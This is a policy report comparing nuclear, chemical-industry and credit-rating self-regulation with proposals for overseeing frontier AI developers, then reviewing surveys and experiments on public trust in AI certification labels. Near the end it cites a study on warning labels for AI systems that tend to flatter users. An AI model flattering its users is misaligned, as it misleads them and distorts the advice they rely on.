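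The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. It found that a team of about 20 people inspects each site every two years. A third of them are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest work at other companies' plants and join for that inspection only. The team spends two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where it looks at maintenance and training and watches operators in a control-room simulator. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want plants to treat safety as box-ticking.

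INPO then grades the site from 1, the best, to 5. At a conference each year, INPO's president takes the chief executives into a private room and shows them every site's grade, which the public never sees. In 2010, about 40% of sites had a 1, 40% to 50% had a 2, and the rest had a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 means the plant shuts down, but INPO hadn't given one since the late 1980s. At dinner, INPO congratulates the companies with a 1 and doesn't mention the others.

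The operators' mutual insurer also reads the grades at INPO's office and charges lower premiums for sites with better grades. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and none has tried. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), the institute had never needed to suspend a member, though suspension would make it harder for the company to get insurance.

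INPO can hire good inspectors because it matches industry salaries. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, about 33 times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025. It does not lobby for nuclear power because it thinks lobbying would damage its credibility.

### The regulator behind INPO

INPO has no legal authority over its members, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors. Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, but the plant kept running until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered it to shut down in 1987. An industry panel convened by INPO later condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs.

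People disagree about why members listen to INPO. *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010) credits the involvement of chief executives and tough private reviews more than federal authority or fines. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), puts more weight on the NRC, which he described as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The Peach Bottom case supports Rees, because more than two years of pressure from INPO hadn't fixed the plant.

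### Did INPO make reactors safer?

In the early 1980s, a typical American nuclear plant produced 63% of its potential electricity output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had each fallen to about a seventh of the 1980s level. These figures come from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) itself, but the BP Deepwater Horizon commission concluded that INPO appeared to have helped the industry improve.

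It's much harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because no American operators stayed outside it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that they studied chemicals because researchers can't easily isolate a programme's effect when almost every company in an industry joins at the same time. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and changes of ownership later helped. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, linked deregulation and the concentration of reactors in fewer companies to a 10% increase in operating efficiency, mostly from fewer and shorter outages.

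Financial incentives also helped self-regulation work in nuclear power, because preventing an emergency shutdown makes a plant safer and saves it money. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. A frontier developer, by contrast, loses sales while it delays a model for another month of testing.

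INPO has also missed serious dangers. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a cavity through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the high-pressure cooling water. GAO (2004) called this the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island. One of INPO's main jobs is to spread operating experience, but a task force concluded that the NRC, the owner and the nuclear industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience, and that the damage had been preventable, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

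Confidentiality makes such failures harder for outsiders to catch. The campaign group Public Citizen compared 56 INPO reports with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. According to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*, the group accused the NRC of shielding INPO's findings from the public and failing to address issues in all eight areas those findings covered. The usual defence of confidentiality is that plant staff speak more openly to inspectors if their admissions won't be made public.

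INPO may also find it harder to keep the whole industry in its membership. Camacho reported that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit fully. The NRC also plans to inspect plants less often, and its chairman has justified this by citing the industry's own safety culture. The regulator that backs INPO could therefore become weaker just as companies that never accepted INPO's standards start running reactors.

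### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care the next year. The main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it a few years later and required all its members to take part.

The American programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The pollution code required an ongoing reduction in waste but didn't say how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The programme required no outside check, and the association had never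 expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because many chemical companies had stayed out of the association and federal law made factories report their toxic emissions. They used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Between 130 and 160 of these companies took part in the programme.

They first weighted each chemical by its danger, using the size of spill that a factory had to report to the government. The limit was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. A plant's weighted emissions were

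E = Σ (pounds emitted of each chemical / reportable spill in pounds).

They then estimated what a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry would normally emit that year, and classed plants that emitted more as dirty and those that emitted less as clean.

Over the decade, the whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half. Anyone who had looked only at members would have seen a large improvement and might have credited Responsible Care. But companies outside it improved faster. After adjusting for size and other differences, King and Lenox found that non-members' annual rate of reduction was 10.8 percentage points higher from 1990 onwards than in the three years before. For members the gain was only

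10.8 − 9.1 = 1.7 points.

Members also fell behind when King and Lenox compared them with similar companies in the same year. That result was not statistically significant in a second test, which compared each company with its own past, but this test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The safest conclusion is that membership did not speed up members' progress. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to the companies outside it.

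### Why polluters joined

Companies that polluted more than others of their size and sector were more likely to be members, which is a form of adverse selection. A company that environmental groups are already attacking gains a lot from a badge of accepted practice. A clean company gains less, and it has to share the badge with polluters. Unless someone turns bad performers away, membership can become a slight indication of poor performance.

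Most of the members in 1990 had belonged to the association before the programme existed, so they can't have joined in order to be seen as part of the programme. But the companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than those that stayed out. Large and well-known companies were more likely to be members, perhaps because a company like DuPont has so much to lose from the industry's bad reputation that it will pay to improve that reputation even if others don't.

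Besides adverse selection, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses moral hazard, in which a company relaxes once it has joined, and free riding, in which it leaves the work to others. The Frontier Model Forum's entry conditions offer some protection against adverse selection but little against moral hazard.

### Pollution and accidents moved in different directions

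King and Lenox couldn't fully correct for companies' reasons for joining. The programme would look worse than it was if companies joined because they found pollution unusually hard to reduce, and better than it was if they joined because they already planned to clean up.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to solve this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons a company might join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. In an example from their working paper, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join Responsible Care, but it wouldn't directly make Dow clean up a plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant then became cleaner than similar plants elsewhere, the programme would probably be the cause.

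Plants whose owners took part in the programme emitted 15.9% more weighted pollution than equivalent plants whose owners didn't. Emissions across all the plants were falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals three to four years of progress. The comparison could make the programme look worse than it was if, for example, a company under pressure in New Jersey moved its dirtiest work to Louisiana.

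The same two economists got a much better result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years. An accident counted if it killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had more of these accidents, about 1.6 a year per 100 plants against 1.1 elsewhere. But after correcting for which companies joined, the researchers estimated that members would have had 4.31 without the programme and 1.32 with it:

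4.31 − 1.32 = 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants, or 69%.

This very large correction implies that without Responsible Care, members' plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as other plants had. The result is also significant only at the 10% level (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, slides). A second method, which matches each member's plant with a similar plant outside the programme, gives a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates suggest that the programme reduced accidents, but the true effect could be far smaller than 69%.

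Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the results differ because companies had a stronger incentive to prevent accidents than to cut pollution. An accident can lead to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent many accidents by paying closer attention. Cutting pollution usually takes expensive new equipment and brings little financial return if the emissions are legal. Responsible Care seems to have worked best where it reminded companies to do what was already in their interest.

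### What outside certification added

By the 1990s, campaigners doubted that members were keeping even their simpler promises. In 1992, campaigners called 192 facilities with nine questions about policies that members were supposed to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. When campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to give the information.

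From 2005, the association required members to get certificates from independent auditors. Many critics had asked for this, but researchers have not detected a benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Serious accidents are rare, so that study could have missed a small improvement.

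One likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems, as auditors do under ISO/IEC 42001, and the programme still set no limit on emissions. The law had also come to require most of what the programme did. According to Quality Digest, 87% of Responsible Care went beyond regulatory requirements in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002.

The programme may have done more for the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other chemical companies after Responsible Care began. If the pollution studies are right, the industry gained this protection even though the programme's members became no cleaner than their competitors.

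### When the borrower pays for the rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's, S&P and Fitch dominate the business. They aren't self-regulatory organisations, but the company that issues a bond chooses and pays the agency that rates it, much as developers will hire their own auditors under the White House accord.

Investors used to pay for ratings by subscription. Moody's began charging the issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the years in between as a natural experiment. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave the same bonds lower ratings. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where its conflict of interest was greater, because the expected fees were higher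 or the credit was weaker.

An issuer can get a flattering rating even if every agency is honest. It asks several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hires the most favourable one, which is known as rating shopping. Suppose each agency makes independent errors that average zero, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of one grade. If the issuer picks the better of two opinions, the published rating will be too high by an average of

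1/√π ≈ 0.56 grades.

With three agencies the figure is about 0.85. Investors see only the rating the issuer bought, so they don't know how many others it turned down. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) showed that shopping becomes more attractive as products become more complex, because honest ratings of them differ more. A frontier developer that asked three evaluators for a preliminary view and hired the one least concerned about its model would have the same advantage.

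Before 2008, the most profitable new products were pools of loans, many of them mortgages, which banks divided into slices. Investors in the top slice got their money first, so an agency could rate that slice AAA even if many of the loans were risky. The larger the AAA slice, the more a bank could earn. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared the ratings of 916 such products with the agency's own model results. The agency often approved a larger AAA slice than its model supported, and the products with the biggest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Of the AAA-rated products issued before April 2007, 91.2% met only the agency's standard for AA, the next grade down.

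The rating agencies had valuable reputations to protect, which should have restrained them. But regulations required or encouraged many banks and funds to hold highly rated securities, so issuers needed high ratings whether or not investors believed them. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis.

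Competition didn't improve credit ratings either. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as Fitch grew, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting default. The same could happen if several private bodies competed to oversee AI developers, unless officials were willing to withdraw authorisation from lenient bodies.

In 2010, the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to some securities, an approach similar to the random assignment of auditors that succeeded in Gujarat. The final law only required a study, and issuers still choose their rating agencies.

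### What separated success from failure

| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 | Credit rating before 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked | INPO's staff and employees of other operators | The company itself | An agency the issuer chose |
| Who saw the result | Chief executives and the insurer | The association | Everyone, but only for the agency hired |
| Cost of a bad result | Pressure from peers, higher premiums, possible action by the NRC | Gentle pressure from the association | A lower price, unless another agency was kinder |
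| Ease of escape | Very hard | Easy | Easy |
| Outcome | Much safer plants; INPO's share of the credit uncertain | Probably fewer accidents, no less pollution | Inflated ratings |

Andrew King, who co-wrote the chemical study, writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes have three features: they can draw on outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation; they evaluate compliance clearly and impartially; and they have a forum for revising the rules. The later studies of Responsible Care suggest that outside checks achieve little on their own. INPO's inspectors come from the industry, but a bad grade has worse consequences for a plant than any chemical company faced for ignoring a code.

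The BP Deepwater Horizon commission added that a safety body should have nothing to do with lobbying. The American Petroleum Institute wrote the oil industry's safety standards while representing the industry in Washington. One industry representative told the commission that these standards had become the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could meet. Federal regulators relied on them for their own rules. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate among offshore workers was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, even though many of the same companies worked in both. The commission attributed the gap to differences in regulation and safety culture. It urged the industry to create a body like INPO outside the institute, but in 2011 the industry set up its new Center for Offshore Safety within the institute.

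The commission also described a regulator that relied too heavily on voluntary arrangements. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

### How well the precedents fit frontier AI

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having few companies. INPO had 26 member utilities in 2010, and six companies signed the White House accord. Members of such a small group can easily meet and tell whether the others are doing their share. But most electric utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by helping one another, whereas AI developers sell to the same customers. INPO's members kept sharing safety information after some of them began to compete, which suggests that cooperation can survive competition once it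 is well established.

AI developers' reputations are also less closely tied together than nuclear operators' were. After Three Mile Island, every operator had reason to fear that one more accident would close the whole industry. If one AI developer has a serious accident, governments may restrict all of them, but its customers can also quickly move to a rival, so other developers could either lose or gain.

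The lack of an agreed measure of safety is a bigger obstacle. INPO can count emergency shutdowns and measure radiation doses. In the chemical industry, the law made every factory report its emissions, whether or not it belonged to Responsible Care. Only these reports allowed researchers to discover that the programme wasn't reducing pollution. Frontier AI has no comparable record. A count of serious incidents, reported by all developers in the same way, would be a start, though it would be little help in assessing dangers that have not yet caused an incident.

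AI also changes much faster than reactors. INPO visits a limited number of fixed sites, which use a few well-known designs, once every two years. When the BP Deepwater Horizon commission asked whether INPO's methods would suit oil drilling, ExxonMobil's chief executive replied that his industry kept moving to new places and new technologies. Another official warned that companies might not let rivals' experts see their confidential technology. Both objections apply more strongly to AI developers. Google employees could hardly spend two weeks inside OpenAI, so an AI version of INPO would need many more inspectors of its own and fewer on loan from other developers.

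*Public vs Private Bodies: Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) compares nine auditing systems from other industries. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could do security and governance audits, and tests that use a model only from the outside, under public oversight. The paper estimates that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff for this, as it does in nuclear safety. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu et al., 2022) reviews audits in finance, health and environmental regulation and concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make developers accountable. How well an audit works depends heavily on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor can see and what happens afterwards.

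International competition may be the hardest difference to overcome. A badly run reactor abroad can damage the industry's reputation, but it can't take an American plant's customers. A foreign AI developer that skips expensive tests can offer its model to anyone with an internet connection. After the Chernobyl accident, nuclear operators formed a worldwide association in 1989 whose members also review one another's plants. But no worldwide regulator backs it, and the company that ran the Fukushima plant in Japan was a member when three of its reactors melted down in 2011.

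## What surveys and experiments show about public trust

In surveys, large majorities want someone outside the company to check powerful AI systems. Researchers have also run experiments on whether seeing a certificate from such a check makes people trust a system more. Some found a clear rise in trust, and others found none. Most asked about imaginary products, such as a program that screens job applicants, so their results may not carry over to frontier models.

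### What people say they want

The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) is the broadest recent survey, covering more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, and 70% believed regulation was needed, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*. Jersey Finance's *Global Study* reports that 43% thought current regulation was adequate. The researchers also asked about assurance mechanisms, the checks that might make people more willing to trust AI. People answering such questions are predicting their own reactions, and experiments can test those predictions.

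In the United States, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, found in 2025 that majorities favoured government regulation, independent expert testing and company collaboration on shared rules. Public Citizen reports that 72% said independent experts should test AI products, and 80% wanted the government to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. Americans therefore don't seem to object to companies writing standards together, as long as someone else does the testing. Brundage and colleagues cite polling in which the public preferred testing by independent experts to direct government testing.

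Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a poll of 1,690 American adults taken on June 18 and 19, 2026. Of those polled, 89% supported making AI companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" for their most powerful systems. The same share supported independent review of these systems before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky one.

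Those questions didn't mention costs, and the reported answers don't include "not sure". Verasight did offer that option when it asked who should have the final say in a safety dispute, and 35% chose it, while 49% chose the government and 16% chose the companies. When asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they didn't know enough to answer. The 89% who support independent review therefore probably include many people who had given it little thought before the survey.

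Opinions of the industry's own proposals were worse. In the Verasight poll, 43% thought companies had designed their proposed regulations mainly to benefit themselves, while 9% thought the main purpose was to protect the public. Another 33% said they didn't have enough information.

Americans don't have much confidence in the government or companies to handle AI well. In a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in US companies to develop and use it responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats had become more sceptical of the government than Republicans. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), people who distrusted AI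 companies to use AI responsibly outnumbered those who trusted them by 14 percentage points, and the gap was wider for the federal government.

These results are compatible with strong support for a federal power to block models, because someone can want officials to have that power and still doubt that they will use it well. Independent reviewers may be popular partly because they are neither the government nor the companies. But probably few respondents had a particular reviewer in mind or considered who would pay for the work.

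### When people have to choose

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person was shown pairs of hypothetical regulations and chose between the two in each pair. The regulations could differ in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether they were national or international. This design let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

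People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They chose proposals with government control only 3 points more often than those with company control, or about 51.5% of the time versus 48.5%. Both figures would be 50% if this feature made no difference.

Respondents preferred government control in only four of the seven countries: China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by firms, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to private regulators where the state is less well equipped to govern complex technology. Across all seven countries, respondents had no clear preference about who should regulate AI in the workplace.

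People strongly favour regulation, but many care much less about who does it. Even the less popular options got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. Lundgren and Tallberg offered only governments and technology firms as regulators, so their experiment didn't test how people would judge a private body overseen by a government agency, as FINRA is, or an independent auditor.

### What happens when people see a label

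*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment with 302 Swiss adults. Each person chose a low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and a high-stakes one, such as screening job applicants, and rated their trust in both. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss certificate based on 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Finally, they rated the same systems again, this time as if each had the label.

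Trust rose in both cases, and more when the stakes were high. The effects on trust and willingness to use the systems were small to medium (0.27 to 0.51 standard deviations). But the same people gave both sets of ratings, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The foundation behind the label also paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey, though the researchers say they designed and analysed it independently.

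Comparing separate groups reduces the guessing problem, and de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, did this in three experiments. The largest had 846 participants, recruited to match the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. Some read about an AI system that had received a label from a specialist foundation, and others read about the same system without one. People who saw the label had more confidence in the system's competence, by

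(5.06 − 4.27) / 1.2 ≈ 0.66 standard deviations.

The effect was about the same for screening job applicants as for recommending music. In another of the experiments, with 232 people, a label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain label did.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found no such effect. Its 520 participants in Germany imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it to give a financial adviser to invest. One group had a human adviser, and the other three had an automated one called FinBot. The first FinBot group read nothing about quality checks. The second read that TÜV, a German inspection organisation best known for checking cars, had certified FinBot. The third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that FinBot worked correctly.

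| Experiment | Scale | Trust without a label | Trust with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, high stakes | 0 to 100 | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Scharowski and colleagues, low stakes | 0 to 100 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| de Almeida and colleagues, largest experiment | 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 5.06 |
| Tausch and colleagues | 1 to 5 | 3.16 | 3.06 with a certificate, 3.04 with a proof |

People in the three FinBot groups also invested similar amounts, averaging €51,673 without any assurance, €54,454 with the certificate and €56,020 with the proof. The differences were not statistically significant.

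One possible explanation is that the two experiments described the label differently. Tausch and colleagues told the second group that certification did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly. Participants in the British experiment read that a panel of experts had verified the system against criteria for trustworthy AI, and they saw no comparable warning. Describing a certificate's limits honestly may remove much of its effect, which would give companies a commercial reason to omit the description.

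*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes a theory that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and have less effect for systems that people already strongly trust or distrust.

### Who awards the label

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer et al., 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, but trust did rise among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) tested different certificate designs on 203 Germans. The choice of certifying organisation had the largest effect on how trustworthy people thought the AI was, while certification by the company itself had a negligible effect.

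These results agree with what respondents in Switzerland told Scharowski and colleagues about who should award a label. About 49% named the government and 37% a non-governmental organisation, but only 5% named a company. A government label might increase trust less in the United States, where two-thirds of adults doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively.

An industry body such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI falls somewhere between a company and an independent certifier, and its effect on trust may depend on which one the public thinks it resembles. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen argues that the public will not see evaluators as independent unless they have independent funding and guaranteed access to the companies.

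Kahdan and colleagues also found that, for high-risk uses, people trusted a certificate for the AI application itself more than one for the company's development process or management system. For low-risk uses, they trusted a management system certificate most. Several frontier developers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which cover the management system.

### When a label misleads

A label that raises trust doesn't necessarily help people, since the trust may be misplaced. FinBot and the systems in the British experiment are fictional, so nobody could be right or wrong to trust them. To test whether a label leads to warranted trust, researchers have to give people systems of different quality and check whether they trust the better ones more.

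OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, people with a certified system trusted it more than those with an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. After they had used it, trust depended most on the system's reliability, and the certificate no longer affected it directly. People were more disappointed when a certified system performed badly than when an uncertified one did. But the certificate also made people more likely to follow an unreliable system's advice when that advice was correct.

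Tausch and colleagues found something similar when they told participants how their investments had turned out after five years. Whether the investments had gained 10% a year or lost 3% affected trust far more than the certificate had.

Experience corrects some misplaced trust. For example, a user who receives bad investment advice will eventually notice the loss. Experience helps much less with the dangers that frontier standards address, because ordinary use doesn't reveal them. If a lenient audit leads people to trust a careless developer, they may have no reason to reconsider until something goes wrong.

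People can also assume that a label covers more than it does. Tausch and colleagues describe 1999 research on WebTrust, a seal that assured shoppers about a website's business and security practices. Shoppers who saw the seal expected better products, although it did not cover product quality. Someone who hears that an auditor has approved an AI company's safety controls might likewise assume that the company's chatbot gives accurate medical advice.

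Some of the 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed warned that a label without information about accuracy could produce "blind trust". Only two of the 12 found that the "fair user interaction" criterion covered what they had expected. In the FinBot experiment, people who read about the mathematical proof felt they understood the adviser better than people who had not read about any checks, but they did not trust it more.

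Amtivo's *Britain's Trust Problem* reports a survey of 1,560 British adults in which about 72% had never checked whether a trust mark was genuine or wouldn't know how. In the same survey, 32% thought they recognised at least one of three marks that the company had invented. Amtivo sells certification, so it benefits if people worry about fake marks, and the survey did not concern AI.

Labels can also affect products that don't have them. In the British experiment, seeing a labelled AI system lowered people's confidence in the competence of a second, unlabelled one by 0.30 points on the seven-point scale. That is useful if the unlabelled system is worse. But if the check is so easy that careless companies pass it, a careful start-up that can't afford the audit will lose customers for no good reason.

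### What people say and what they do

Most of these studies record attitudes or intentions, which can differ from behaviour. Tausch and colleagues cite earlier survey research in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers said certification was very important when choosing a financial adviser. In their own experiment, a certificate made no significant difference to how much money people handed over. The money was imaginary, though, so people might behave differently with their own savings.

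*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar gap in an experiment with 2,610 people. Warnings that an AI system tended to flatter its users lowered people's trust in its morality by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had only a limited effect on how far its advice influenced them. A regulator who relied on warnings would therefore have to check whether people acted differently, as well as whether they remembered the warning and thought less of the product.

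The evidence for certificates on frontier models is even less direct. The imaginary job-screening software had one purpose, and participants could easily picture being rejected by it, whereas a frontier model has thousands of uses. Its worst dangers may also fall on people who never use it and so can't protect themselves by choosing a certified product.

### Has any pledge changed public opinion?

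Gallup has asked Americans since 2023 whether they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The share who trusted them "a lot" or "some" rose from 21% that year to 31% in May 2025 (Gallup, *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly*, 2025), then fell to 27% in 2026 (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026).

Trust rose during the years when AI companies made their White House and Seoul commitments, but the commitments may not have caused the rise. People also gained more experience with AI over the same period, and Gallup asked about businesses in general, most of which had not made these commitments. The later fall in trust doesn't show that the commitments failed, since news about jobs or accidents could have outweighed their effect.

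None of the surveys described here isolates the effect of a pledge, standard or accord on trust. A pollster could measure this fairly cheaply for the White House accord. A random third of respondents would read nothing about it, another third would read that the companies had promised to hire external auditors, and the rest would also read that each company chooses its own auditor. Everyone would then answer the same question about trust. If the second group trusted the companies more than the first but the third did not, the accord's effect on trust would depend on people not knowing that the companies choose their own auditors.

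### Jobs, privacy and catastrophic risks

The standards written for frontier AI deal mainly with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, but many people have other worries, including job losses. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% the year before. YouGov (2026) also found in February that most Americans expected fewer jobs.

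The people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed worried most about their data, including who could see it and how companies stored it. Survey respondents rated security and data protection the most important of the label's criteria, at 88 and 85 out of 100. Even so, only 55% of respondents said the label addressed their concerns about AI.

Technical standards could do more about privacy than about jobs. A standard can limit how long a company keeps customers' conversations, and an auditor can check whether it deletes them on time. But an AI system good enough to replace an accountant is working as its developer intended, so it would pass a safety test. Governments would have to deal with the job losses through taxes, training and unemployment benefits.

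The different concerns also make surveys about "safety" easy to misuse. Participants in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment read about the benefits and risks of AI in workplaces, policing or warfare before choosing between proposals. Some who chose safety over innovation may have been thinking about layoffs or police surveillance, so their answers are weak evidence of public demand for tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon. Verasight's survey is better evidence because its questions were about safety tests and independent review of the most powerful systems.

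Standards for catastrophic risks may do little for trust among people with other concerns, though they are worth having if they prevent catastrophes. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75%, while the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%. The two changes may be unrelated, but better tests for biological weapons risks are unlikely to reverse either.
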